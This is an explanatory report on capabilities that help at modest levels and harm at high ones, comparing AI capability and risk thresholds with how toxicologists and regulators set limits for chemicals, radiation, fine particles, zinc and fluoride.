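# AI capabilities that help at modest levels and endanger at high ones: where regulators can draw the line

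## What is a nonmonotonic benefit-harm curve, and which point on it matters?

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies train general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, on very large collections of text and other data. These models can do a wide range of tasks, and each generation does most of them better than the last. Many of their abilities are dual-use, meaning that people can use the same ability for good or harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a model that helps scientists develop new medicines and might also help terrorists develop new toxins.

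For some abilities, the balance between benefit and harm may shift as models improve. Candidates include knowledge of biology, persuasion, and autonomy, which is the ability to carry out long tasks without supervision. Each is useful at a modest level and could be dangerous at a high one. A regulator who wants the benefit without the danger needs to know the level beyond which more of the ability is no longer worth having.

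An AI system's capability level is how well it can do a given kind of task. Its score on a test is only an estimate of that level. A benefit-harm curve plots benefit minus harm to society against the capability level.

Toxicologists, who study how a substance's effects change with the dose, distinguish monotonic from nonmonotonic curves. A monotonic curve may be straight or bent, but its slope never changes sign, as *A Clash of Old and New Scientific Concepts in Toxicity* explains. In *Opinion on the impact of non-monotonic dose responses*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, More, Benford and colleagues (2021) define a nonmonotonic curve as one whose slope changes sign at some point "along the range of doses examined". The range matters for AI because developers start at low capability levels and work up, and a curve that turns at a high level looks monotonic to anyone who has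 measured only the levels before the turn.

A curve can turn when two effects overlap, even if each effect only rises or only falls. As vitamin intake grows, for example, the risk of deficiency falls and the risk of poisoning rises. Noise can also make a curve appear to turn. More and colleagues describe an earlier review of 179 data sets from animal experiments, in which only 10 passed all six checks for a real turn. In most of the data sets, a single outlying dose group was the likely cause of the apparent turn.

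### An invented example

Suppose a capability at level *c* brings a benefit of 56*c* − *c*² and a harm of *c*³, both in the same unit of social value. The formulas are invented and don't describe a real system. At level 0, the capability does not exist and the net benefit is zero.

| Capability level | Benefit | Harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 1 | 54 |
| 2 | 108 | 8 | 100 |
| 3 | 159 | 27 | 132 |
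| 4 | 208 | 64 | 144 |
| 5 | 255 | 125 | 130 |
| 6 | 300 | 216 | 84 |
| 7 | 343 | 343 | 0 |
| 8 | 384 | 512 | −128 |

Benefit and harm both rise at every step, but net benefit rises and then falls because harm eventually grows faster than benefit. Going from level 3 to level 4 adds 49 units of benefit and 37 of harm, so net benefit rises. Going from 4 to 5 adds 47 of benefit and 61 of harm, so it falls. The slope of the net curve is 56 − 2*c* − 3*c*², which is zero at the peak, *c* = 4. Even if benefit grew steadily by 56 units a level, net benefit would still peak, only slightly later, at about 4.3, because harm accelerates.

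*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) derives a similar curve from a different concern. It models a society in which AI gives people increasingly accurate personal advice. Good decisions require both general knowledge, which a community builds up and shares, and knowledge of one's own circumstances. People produce both when they study a problem, but they study mostly for their own benefit. More accurate advice about their circumstances improves their decisions now but gives them less reason to study, so general knowledge later declines. As the advice gets better, further improvements help less because there is less left to improve, and they do more harm because losing general knowledge hurts more when little remains.

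Under a technical condition, long-run welfare in this model rises to a single peak and then falls as accuracy increases. Without that condition, it can change direction twice. Where people cut their efforts very sharply as the rewards weaken, there is also a cliff, an accuracy beyond which general knowledge vanishes and welfare drops to zero. The peak can be dangerously close to this cliff. For a community that pools knowledge extremely well, the formulas put the peak at more than four fifths of the accuracy at which the cliff comes.

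The model is purely theoretical and does not estimate where today's systems sit on the curve. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), a critical appraisal, treats the turn from benefit to harm as a hypothesis to test. It points out that the turn depends on how strongly people cut their effort and on the assumption that each kind of knowledge needs the other. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that the best level of AI accuracy is finite only if AI does not improve the pooling of general knowledge too quickly.

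### Peak, break-even point and inflection point

In policy talk, "inflection point" can mean any of several places on such a curve, and they can lie far apart.

The peak is the level with the greatest net benefit, which is level 4 in the example. A regulator who could set capability freely should stop there.

The break-even point is the level beyond which total harm exceeds total benefit, here level 7. If the only choice is between free use and a complete ban, the ban is better beyond this point. At level 6, society is still 84 units better off than it would be without the capability, so free use is preferable to a ban, even though society is 60 units worse off than at level 4. A regulator who set the limit at the break-even point would allow every step from level 4 to level 7. Each of those steps does more harm than good, and together they erase the entire gain of 144 units.

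Even for bans, the break-even point works as a rule only if no other model remains available. If a regulator bans a model at level 6 while an older one at level 4 stays on the market, society gets a net benefit of 144 instead of 84, so a ban is worthwhile well before level 7.

An inflection point is a place where a curve's bend reverses. The invented net curve has none because it bends downward throughout. From level 1 onwards, the successive changes in net benefit are 46, 32, 12, −14, −46, −84 and −128, each lower than the one before. Anyone looking for an inflection point would therefore miss the curve's peak, which is where the changes turn from positive to negative.

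An inflection point on the harm curve can be informative, because it can mark the level at which harm begins to accelerate. In the example, harm accelerates from the start. If the harm formula were instead 8 + (*c* − 2)³, harm would grow by 7, 1, 1, 7 and 19 over the first five levels, slowing until the inflection point at level 2 and speeding up afterwards. With the original benefit formula, net benefit would still keep rising until almost level 6. Accelerating harm is a good reason to test more often and prepare safeguards, but it does not by itself show that the next step would do more harm than good.

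Real restrictions also don't return society exactly to the peak of the curve. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, describe a "Misuse-Use Tradeoff", in which restricting a capability can cut legitimate use by more than it cuts misuse. At the time, the filter on DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, blocked a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. A regulator who blocks level 6 with similarly blunt tools may end up with much less than the 144 units the curve shows at level 4.

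### Why the peak depends on values

Estimates of benefit and harm depend on facts, such as medicines discovered or attacks carried out, and on judgments about how much each of them counts. Anderljung and Hazell call the notion of harmful consequences "value-laden" and misuse a contentious and political concept. Weighing benefits and harms differently moves the points on the curve even when the technology stays the same. In the invented example, counting every unit of harm twice moves the peak from 4 to about 2.9 and the break-even point from 7 to about 5. Leaving out half of the benefit, say because it goes to people in other countries, moves both points by the same amount. A developer who collected all the benefit and bore only half of the harm would stop at about 5.5.

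*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an economic counterpart to that last case. In the model, an extra unit of AI capacity is worth less to society than to the investor who pays for it, because the investor ignores its effects on wages and on the risks that all firms share. Investors can therefore build past the point that is best for people, in which case a small, coordinated cut would raise human welfare.

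The peak also depends on how much weight a regulator gives to rare disasters. Koessler and colleagues cite a limit used in the Dutch nuclear industry, under which an accident that kills 10 people may have a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 a year, and one that kills 100 people at most 1 in 10 million. The permitted probability is a hundred times lower for ten times the deaths. A regulator who cared only about expected deaths would have made it ten times lower, so the Dutch limit reflects an extra aversion to large accidents. Across industries and countries, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

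In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones calculates how far such attitudes can move a stopping point. He supposes that advanced AI raises economic growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of ending humanity for each year of use. Society chooses how many years to run it. Jones varies the amount of use, not the capability level, but the trade-off has the same structure. Another year is worthwhile as long as the extra growth outweighs the expected loss of life. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them relative to what they consume, and eventually another year of AI is no longer worth the risk.

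How soon that happens depends on how quickly additional consumption loses its appeal, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. With a coefficient of 1, society runs the AI for 40 years, becomes about 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a coefficient of 2, it stops after 4.5 years, and with a coefficient of 3, after 2.4 years. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, society should not start at all under any of the three coefficients. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", so the results are not forecasts. But they show that two people who agree on every fact can differ more than tenfold on when to stop, and that no capability test would resolve their disagreement.

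The acceptable risk also depends on who benefits. Poor people, for whom extra consumption matters more, would accept larger gambles than rich people. Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk. In a variant where AI brings unlimited consumption but carries a one-off risk of extinction, it lowers the largest acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% (at a coefficient of 2). If the AI also halves death rates, the same change in weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because so many future people would enjoy the longer lives. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) instead calculates how far away an extinction that is certain to happen would have to be for faster growth until then to be worth it. Under one set of assumptions, it would have to be about 196 years away, and further with more patience or more risk aversion.

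### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A regulator who has chosen a point on the curve can write it into a rule as a risk threshold or a capability threshold. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold is a capability level that triggers safeguards or restrictions, such as the level at which a model can give usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon.

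Risk thresholds address what people care about, but AI risks are very hard to estimate, and capabilities are easier to test. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then trace the steps from capability to harm to find the capability level at which risk would exceed that limit. They recommend that companies rely mainly on this capability threshold in their decisions.

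In practice, AI developers often skip the first of these steps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that they mostly use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk and often neglect outside factors such as the number and skill of likely attackers. OpenAI's safety framework, for instance, defines harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds no explicit link between that definition and the company's capability thresholds.

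The missing factors shift the curve. The same capability can have different consequences depending on who uses it, what it connects to and how much authority people delegate to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that capability alone supplies no universal boundary between useful help and danger. A model that anyone can download has a different harm curve from the same model restricted to vetted laboratories, so the benefit-harm curve has its own peak under each release condition.

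Neither kind of threshold takes benefit into account. In the invented example, a limit of 100 units on harm happens to allow level 4 and forbid level 5, which is the right cutoff, while a limit of 30 would stop development at level 3. Only the benefit column shows which limit is better. Koessler and colleagues therefore want regulators to weigh benefits when they define a risk threshold, and to make it less strict where the benefits are greater.

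Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis a poor fit for safety-critical AI decisions under high uncertainty, because it copes badly with harms that nobody can quantify. This is a serious objection to reading a precise limit off a fitted curve. It is a weaker objection to distinguishing the peak from the break-even point, because a regulator can use that distinction with only a rough judgment about whether the next step adds more harm than benefit. Turning such judgments into workable limits is still an open problem, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists practical thresholds for unacceptable capabilities among the problems that need research.

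## How do toxicologists and environmental regulators turn a dose-response curve into a limit?

Regulators have used incomplete and noisy data to set limits on chemicals for more than seventy years. A contaminant in food usually doesn't benefit the person who eats it, so toxicologists plot only its harm against the dose, in a dose-response curve, and look for a dose low enough to be safe. Regulators seldom look for the dose with the greatest net benefit. Vitamins and other substances that help at low doses need extra steps.

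For a chemical in food or water, toxicologists choose a harmful effect, fit a curve to the data on that effect, and use the curve to find a starting dose, called the point of departure. They divide this dose by uncertainty factors, which allow for gaps in the data, and compare the result with the amount people actually take in.

### Choosing the harmful effect

Most of the data come from animals. In a typical study, researchers give each of several groups a different dose, leave a control group unexposed and record many possible effects. The limit can depend on which of those effects it is based on.

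In one experiment, researchers gave pregnant rats the fungicide vinclozolin at six doses from 3.125 to 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Their male offspring had a shortened distance between anus and genitals, a sign of disturbed sexual development, and this effect seemed to follow a straight line down to the lowest dose. Malformations of the reproductive tract appeared only at the two highest doses. A regulator who looked only at malformations could have concluded that the four lower doses were safe. Hass, Christiansen and colleagues (2013), in *Input for the REACH-review in 2013 on endocrine disrupters*, point out that rare malformations may seem to start at a certain dose because they seldom show up in small groups of animals at lower doses.

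Assessors often pick the effect that gives the lowest point of departure. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022), written for the European Food Safety Authority, also lets them consider how precise each estimate is and what the effect means biologically. Two competent assessors can therefore choose different effects from the same study.

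### Two ways to find a point of departure

The traditional point of departure is the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest tested dose at which a study detects no harmful effect. If even the lowest tested dose causes detectable harm, regulators start from that dose and divide it by an extra factor of up to 10.

A NOAEL shows only that any harm at that dose was too small for the study to detect. If none of 10 animals falls ill, the true rate of illness could still be as high as 31%, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). With 20 animals it could be as high as 17%, and with 50 animals 7%. The EPA's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012) also cites simulations and re-analyses of animal studies in which the response at the NOAEL was on average about 5–20% above that of the control group. A NOAEL also depends on which doses the researchers chose to test,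 because it has to be one of them.

In 1984 the statistician Kenny Crump proposed an alternative, the benchmark dose. The assessor chooses a small change in the effect, called the benchmark response, then fits a curve to all the data and reads off the dose at which the curve predicts that change. For effects that an animal either has or lacks, a common choice is 10% extra risk, meaning that one in ten of the animals that would otherwise have stayed healthy falls ill. If 20% of unexposed animals develop a tumour, the benchmark dose is the one at which the curve reaches 28%. For a continuous measure such as body weight, experts decide how large a change matters biologically. If they have no basis for deciding, they can use a change of one standard deviation of the control group.

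The point of departure is normally the lower confidence bound of the benchmark dose, not the benchmark dose itself. If the fitted curve has the right shape, regulators can be 95% confident that the chosen response does not occur at doses below that bound.

Toxicologists rarely know from biology which curve shape is right. The EPA tells assessors to discard curves that fit badly and to compare the rest with a score that penalises needless complexity. More and colleagues, whose method is standard in Europe, instead average over many models. For continuous measures, they combine eight curve shapes with two assumptions about how the measurements scatter, which gives 16 models. Each shape either only rises or only falls, so the method cannot find a turning point, and an assessor who suspects one has to look for it separately.

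### Why only the benchmark dose rewards better data

An invented example shows how weak evidence affects the two approaches. Two laboratories give animals 100 mg/kg a day of the same substance. In both, 30% of the exposed animals fall ill and none of the unexposed ones do, but one laboratory uses 10 animals in each group and the other uses 50.

| | 10 animals per group | 50 animals per group |
|---|---|---|
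| Ill at 100 mg/kg a day | 3 | 15 |
| Statistically significant? | no | yes |
| NOAEL | 100 | below 100 |
| Benchmark dose (10% response) | 33 | 33 |
| Lower bound of the benchmark dose | about 16 | about 24 |

In the small study, a difference of three animals would occur about one time in five even if the substance had no effect. The difference is therefore not statistically significant, and 100 mg/kg counts as a no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) even though three animals in ten fell ill. In the large study, chance is not a plausible explanation, so the NOAEL must be a lower dose.

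The benchmark dose here comes from a straight line between zero and the observed 30% illness rate, which reaches 10% at 33 mg/kg in both studies. The lower bound comes from the steepest line consistent with the data. With 3 ill animals out of 10, the true rate could be as high as 61%, and a line that steep reaches 10% at about 16 mg/kg. With 15 out of 50, the true rate could be at most 42%, so the lower bound is about 24 mg/kg.

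A manufacturer who wants a lenient limit therefore benefits from a small, noisy study if regulators use the NOAEL, and from a large, careful one if they use the lower bound of the benchmark dose. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013) cites this incentive as one reason for interest in benchmark doses. This incentive matters wherever the party seeking approval also runs the tests, as AI developers often do.

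The difference does not always appear, and its size depends on how researchers analyse the data. The EPA describes a large set of studies of harm to unborn animals, with about 20 litters at each dose. When researchers analysed the share of affected fetuses in each litter, the NOAEL was on average about equal to the lower bound on the dose that causes a 5% response. When they counted only the litters with at least one affected fetus, which discards information, the NOAEL was four to six times higher than that bound.

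Very poor data can also push the lower bound of the benchmark dose so far below the true value that it reflects the quality of the study more than the toxicity of the substance. More and colleagues therefore also calculate an upper bound and use the ratio between the two to judge whether the estimate is usable. Better statistics can help a little. *A new Bayesian framework for dose response modelling and benchmark dose determination* (Aerts, 2026) describes a case study with few animals and a poor design, in which conventional confidence intervals shifted with the number of times the computer resampled the data. Intervals from Bayesian methods, which can also build in results from earlier studies, stayed stable.

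Chiu (2020) cites seven official guidance documents, published between 1995 and 2012, to support the view that the benchmark dose is more scientifically valid than the NOAEL. Regulators still use the NOAEL when no curve fits the data, or when every exposed group already shows the maximum response.

### Dividing by uncertainty factors

Regulators turn a point of departure from laboratory animals into a limit for people by dividing it by uncertainty factors. Suppose the lower bound of the benchmark dose is 5 mg/kg a day. They divide by 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others, which gives 0.05 mg/kg a day. If important studies are missing, for instance on effects during pregnancy, they divide by a further 3, which gives about 0.017 mg/kg a day. For a 60-kilogram adult, this last step lowers the daily limit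 from 3 milligrams to 1.

The 3 stands for half of a tenfold factor on a logarithmic scale. The EPA takes the square root of 10 (3.16) and rounds it to 3, according to training slides from CLU-IN, an American website about cleaning up contaminated land. The agency also applies factors when a study was too short or when harm was already visible at the point of departure. European assessors apply the same factors to a benchmark dose as to a NOAEL.

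Finally, regulators compare the limit with actual exposure. If the most exposed people take in 0.03 mg/kg a day, they are within the limit of 0.05 but well above the limit of 0.017, so whether the regulator has to act depends entirely on the factor for missing studies. For substances that cause cancer by damaging DNA, and for those with too little data to support a limit, European assessors instead report a margin of exposure. This is the point of departure divided by actual exposure, in this case 5 divided by 0.03, or about 167. Officials then judge whether that margin is large enough.

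### Where the tenfold factors came from

In 1954, Lehman and Fitzhugh, two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed dividing by 100. An international expert committee on food additives adopted this factor in 1957, though it called the number arbitrary. At that time, the factor had to cover, among other things, differences between species, illness in the human population, errors in estimating what people eat, and the possibility that additives do more harm together than separately.

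Between the 1970s and the early 1980s, toxicologists reinterpreted the 100-fold safety factor as 10 for differences between species times 10 for differences between people. They kept the factor at 100 even though the new justification no longer included the combined effects of chemicals.

In the early 1990s the toxicologist Andrew Renwick tried to give the two factors of 10 a firmer basis. He split each into one part for how the body absorbs and removes a substance and another for how strongly the body reacts to it. He had little data, as Martin and colleagues recount. He estimated how much people differ in handling substances from measurements on one artificial sweetener and six drugs in healthy adults. He conceded that differences between species in how they handle substances could alone justify a factor of 10. But he chose values that still multiplied to 100, so that the scheme "would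 not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants".

This history is evidence against the common belief that the factor of 100 is a worst-case assumption. Renwick considered it adequate for typical cases, and his tentative factors for individual substances ranged from 1.2 to 7,500. Martin and colleagues say the generally accepted level of protection is at most one extra case of harm per 100,000 to 1 million people, and conclude that nobody can tell whether the limits achieve it.

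*The Future of Uncertainty Factors With In Vitro Studies Using Human Cells* defends the factors, calling it a misconception that they are arbitrary. It argues that three of the five factors the EPA typically uses add no caution and only translate one dose-response curve into another, for example from rats to people. On this view, an approximate translation is better than none, because the curve for people exists whether or not anyone has measured it.

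That is a good argument for having uncertainty factors, but it doesn't settle how large they should be. *The Scientific Basis for Occupational Exposure Limits for Hydrogen Sulphide* compares three expert groups that set substantially different workplace limits for the same toxic gas. The groups relied on nearly the same studies and largely agreed on how to read them. Their limits differed because they applied different uncertainty factors. So even with the same data and curve, the limit depends on a policy choice about how cautious to be.

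Better evidence can reduce the need for that choice. *Scientific Basis of Tolerable Daily Intake Derivation in Japan* examines 46 daily intake limits. Of the 34 that Japanese assessors derived from animal studies, 21 had a total uncertainty factor of 1,000, while none of the 12 derived from human studies had a factor above 10.

### When no dose is known to be safe

An uncertainty factor can lead to a safe dose only if one exists. Hass and colleagues explain that experiments cannot establish whether one does, because every method has a limit of detection below which a small effect looks the same as no effect. Regulators therefore have to use what they know about the biology to assume either that a threshold exists or that it doesn't.

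Toxicologists and regulators have traditionally assumed that most kinds of harm have a threshold, a dose below which the harm does not occur. For cancer, they have assumed that risk falls in a straight line towards zero as the dose falls, partly because a single mutation might be enough to start a tumour. Another reason is that a chemical may add to processes that already cause tumours in unexposed people, in which case even a tiny dose adds some risk.

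The assumption a regulator makes about untested doses affects the limit far more than any single uncertainty factor. Suppose the same point of departure, 5 mg/kg a day, is the lower bound on the dose that causes a 10% extra risk of cancer. A straight line from there to zero assigns a risk of 1 in 1,000 to the earlier limit of 0.05 mg/kg a day. To reduce the risk to one in a million, a regulator using the same experiment would have to set the limit at 0.00005 mg/kg a day, a thousand times lower.

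A straight dose-response line also has no natural point at which to set a limit, so someone has to choose a risk threshold by deciding how much risk is acceptable.

### Radiation and the linear no-threshold model

The best-known use of a straight line is in radiation protection. At high doses, ionising radiation damages DNA and causes cancer. The linear no-threshold model extends this relationship to low doses and treats the added risk of cancer as proportional to the dose, however small. But Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that below a few hundred millirem (a unit of radiation dose), it becomes much harder to tell whether radiation or something else caused a cancer.

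If 100,000 millirem raises a person's risk of dying from cancer by 5 percentage points, the linear model predicts that 100 millirem, the yearly US limit for members of the public, raises it by 1 in 20,000. If one person in five dies of cancer anyway, researchers would need about a billion exposed people and a billion unexposed ones to detect the difference reliably. No study can be that large, so scientists who defend or dispute the model at such doses have to rely on evidence from higher doses and from biology.

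American regulators have dealt with this uncertainty by combining two rules. Operators of nuclear plants, hospitals and laboratories must keep exposure below a dose limit, and they must also keep it "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle known as ALARA. The word "reasonably" lets operators take cost into account, so they keep reducing exposure as long as a further cut is worth what it costs. ALARA therefore resembles a search for the peak of a benefit-harm curve, and operators can apply it without knowing where the safe level is or whether there is one.

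In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear power, to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and ALARA. In 2026 the commission proposed dropping ALARA but keeping the current dose limits. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, reports that a "graded approach" would replace it, with stricter protective measures as workers' doses approach the limits. The Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA. The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change only removes ambiguity, while Pappas warns that people near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses than now. Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, reports that the commission was still preparing to abandon ALARA in late August 2026.

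If the commission goes ahead, protection will depend more on the limits themselves. Under ALARA, an error in a dose limit matters less because operators have to keep doses below the limit wherever they reasonably can. Without that requirement, an operator can treat every dose under the limit as acceptable, much as if the limit were a known threshold for harm.

### Fine particles and the question of cost

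Fine particles in the air, known as PM2.5, pose a similar problem on a much larger scale. They are at most 2.5 micrometres across and can get deep into the lungs. Researchers have not found a concentration below which they are harmless, but the Clean Air Act still requires the EPA to set a national limit at the level "requisite to protect the public health", with "an adequate margin of safety".

When a pollutant has no known safe level, regulators have no threshold from which to measure a margin of safety, so they must judge how much allowance to make for harms that studies may have missed and for unusually sensitive people. Industry groups argued that the EPA should weigh the cost of cleaner air when it makes this judgment. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled that it may not. The justices reasoned that Congress must have left cost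 out of this provision on purpose, because the provision mentions only health while others in the act mention cost explicitly. States consider cost later, when they work out how to meet the limit.

In the same case, a lower court had held that if every concentration above zero does some harm, the EPA has no principle for choosing one number over another, and that Congress cannot give an agency such an open-ended choice. The Supreme Court disagreed, reading "requisite" to mean sufficient but no more than necessary, and held that Congress need not define exactly how much harm is too much. US law therefore allows a regulator to set a limit on a curve with no natural break, as long as the regulator can justify the judgment.

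A limit set this way can be far from the peak of the benefit-harm curve because the EPA does not consider the cost of meeting it. The advantage is that the EPA does not first have to settle what cleaner air will cost, which is often fiercely disputed.

In 2024 the EPA lowered the yearly limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre of air. Its scientific advisers had all agreed that 12 was too high, but most favoured a limit between 8 and 10, while a minority favoured 10 to 11. Under President Trump, the agency asked a federal appeals court to strike down its own rule. *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot* (Daly, 2026) reports that the agency argued, among other things, that its previous leaders had unreasonably failed to consider costs to businesses.

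In June 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld the limit in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). In a petition published by the Kentucky Attorney General, the challengers have since asked the Supreme Court to review, among other points, whether the EPA must ignore cost and feasibility when it revises a limit ahead of the regular schedule.

*PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Steven Jones, 2026) reports that the limit of 9 was still in force in mid-November 2026. A separate court order gives the EPA until February 6, 2027 to decide which areas fail to meet it. The agency began that process in October but said it did not think the standard should be implemented.

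### What the methods assume

Setting limits this way depends on experiments that others can repeat. A toxicologist who doubts a result can rerun the study on the same strain of rat with more animals or more doses. But many studies use only the minimum of three dose groups and a control group. The National Research Council's *Review of the Environmental Protection Agency's State-of-the-Science Evaluation* (2014) calls that design inadequate for identifying complex curves, including those that change direction.

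The methods also assume that the substance does not change. A molecule made next year will be identical to one tested thirty years ago, so old studies remain useful and a limit can stand for decades. The assumption is weaker for mixtures, because people take in many chemicals at once and the combination keeps changing. International pesticide experts considered this problem in 1981 and left their general approach unchanged, noting that the possible interactions were unlimited and that there were very few data on them.

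Finally, regulators need a dose that they can measure, which can be difficult even for air pollution. Steven Jones reports that a type of monitor common in the southern and eastern United States may read too high, which could make some counties appear to exceed the limit. States can ask the EPA to disregard biased readings. They can support these requests because a microgram is a fixed quantity, and technicians can check a suspect monitor by collecting particles on a filter and weighing them.

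## What do regulators do when a substance helps at low doses and harms at high ones?

People need a little zinc to grow, heal and fight infections, but too much makes them ill. A regulator who sought only to eliminate the risk of poisoning could set a limit so low that people fell ill from deficiency. For vitamins, minerals and trace elements, regulators therefore use an acceptable range of oral intake. The risk of deficiency rises as intake falls below this range, and the risk of poisoning rises as intake climbs above it.

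Deficiency and poisoning are separate biological processes, so scientists can study each without the other. For example, when a panel of the US Institute of Medicine set the American and Canadian values for zinc in 2001, it estimated how much zinc the body loses each day and how much people must eat to replace it. The average man needs 9.4 milligrams a day. About half of men need more than that, so the panel added two standard deviations, or roughly 20%, and recommended 11 milligrams, which is enough for about 97 men in 100.

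The panel based the upper limit on a different experiment with different people. Women who took 50 milligrams of zinc a day in supplements, on top of about 10 milligrams in food, showed signs of copper shortage, because zinc interferes with copper absorption. The panel divided the total of 60 milligrams by an uncertainty factor of 1.5 and set the upper limit for adults at 40 milligrams a day.

The panel got its range by putting two results side by side, each from data on an effect that goes only one way. It didn't need to observe people's health improving and then worsening along a single curve. More and colleagues left nutrients out of their 2021 opinion on nonmonotonic curves because existing risk assessment methods already handle them easily.

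People's need for a nutrient limits how cautious a regulator can be. If the panel had divided 60 milligrams by the usual factor of 100, the upper limit for zinc would have been 0.6 milligrams, far less than anyone needs. Even a factor of 10 would have put it at 6 milligrams, below the recommended intake. The range is even narrower for babies aged 7 to 12 months, from a recommended intake of 3 milligrams to an upper limit of 5.

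A limit can also apply to only one form of a substance. In the United States, the recommended magnesium intake for men over 30 is 420 milligrams a day, but the upper limit is 350. The limit can be lower than the recommended intake because it covers only magnesium from supplements and medicines, which can cause diarrhoea, while magnesium in food does not.

### Fluoride in drinking water

Fluoride prevents tooth decay, and American water suppliers have added it since 1945. More than three quarters of the US population now gets fluoridated water, according to *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water*, an analysis by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. Children who take in too much while their adult teeth are forming develop dental fluorosis, which ranges from faint white marks to brown, pitted enamel. High doses over many years weaken bones, and recent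 research links high exposure to lower intelligence in children.

| Fluoride in water (mg per litre) | What the number stands for |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Level that the US Public Health Service recommends |
| 0.9 | Possible safety goal that the EPA calculated but did not adopt |
| 1.4 | European starting point for young children's limits, from dental fluorosis |
| 1.5 | Level above which reviews consistently find lower IQ in children |
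| 2 | Non-binding US limit against unsightly dental fluorosis |
| 4 | US legal maximum |

The legal maximum for fluoride is almost six times the recommended level and well above the level at which scientists now suspect harm. *Protocol for Developing the Fluoride Human Health Toxicity Assessment* (Dishaw, Austin and colleagues, 2026) traces the maximum to 1986, when the EPA wanted to prevent a crippling bone disease. The agency took 10 mg per litre, a level at which the disease had not appeared, and divided it by 2.5 to get 4. In 2006 the National Research Council advised the EPA to lower its safety goal, also 4 mg per litre, because it did not protect children from severe dental fluorosis. The EPA calculated stricter values but postponed a change twice, first because other contaminants had priority and later also because research on children's brains was still under way.

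The main review of that research, the National Toxicology Program's *NTP monograph on the state of the science concerning fluoride exposure* (2024), found with moderate confidence that children exposed to more than about 1.5 mg per litre have lower IQs. It called for more studies of lower exposures. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reached a similar conclusion in 2025 and found the evidence below that level inconclusive. An expert panel for Health Canada considered the effects at low doses too uncertain to support a limit based on IQ.

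In a related analysis, Kyla Taylor and colleagues estimated a loss of about 1.6 IQ points for each extra milligram per litre of fluoride in children's urine. However, they rated 52 of the 74 studies they reviewed as at high risk of bias.

If harm from fluoride begins at 1.5 mg per litre, the recommended level is a little less than half the harmful one. Applying the tenfold uncertainty factor that is routine for other chemicals would lower the limit to 0.15 mg per litre, about a fifth of the recommended level. A regulator therefore cannot keep both the usual safety margin and fluoridation.

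### The court case and what followed

In September 2024 Edward Chen, a federal judge in California, ruled that fluoridating water at 0.7 mg per litre poses an unreasonable risk of reduced IQ, and ordered the EPA to start making a rule. Campaign groups had petitioned the agency to ban fluoridation in 2016 and sued under the Toxic Substances Control Act when it refused. Chen did not need proof of harm at 0.7 mg per litre. Beveridge & Diamond report that he found "not enough of a margin" of safety at the levels typical of American water. The Act requires courts to judge the risk without considering costs or other "nonrisk factors", so the test excludes any benefit to teeth.

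In May 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit threw out the ruling without deciding whether 0.7 mg per litre is safe. The judges objected to how Chen had run the case. After the first trial he paused it, partly to wait for the National Toxicology Program's final monograph, and then held a second trial, although both sides had asked him to decide on the evidence from the first. He now has to decide on that evidence, which means judging the safety margin without the monograph, the most thorough review of the evidence. In August the groups asked the Supreme Court for until October 19 to file an appeal (Food & Water Watch, *Application for an Extension of Time to File a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026).

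Utah and Florida banned fluoridation in 2025, while legislatures in Maine, New Hampshire, Montana and North Dakota rejected bans. The EPA published its plan for a new assessment in August 2026. Its scientists have found 671 human studies of fluoride and either dental fluorosis or brain development, and they will use the best of them to calculate a daily intake that is unlikely to cause harm.

The assessment will not consider tooth decay, by design. The EPA's task is to limit contaminants, and the law forbids it from requiring that anything be added to water for preventive health care. The recommended level of 0.7 balances protection against decay with the risk of fluorosis, but it is only advice, and it dates from 2015, before the review of IQ. A strict new limit could therefore end fluoridation in practice without any federal agency having compared the possible loss of IQ with the protection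 against decay.

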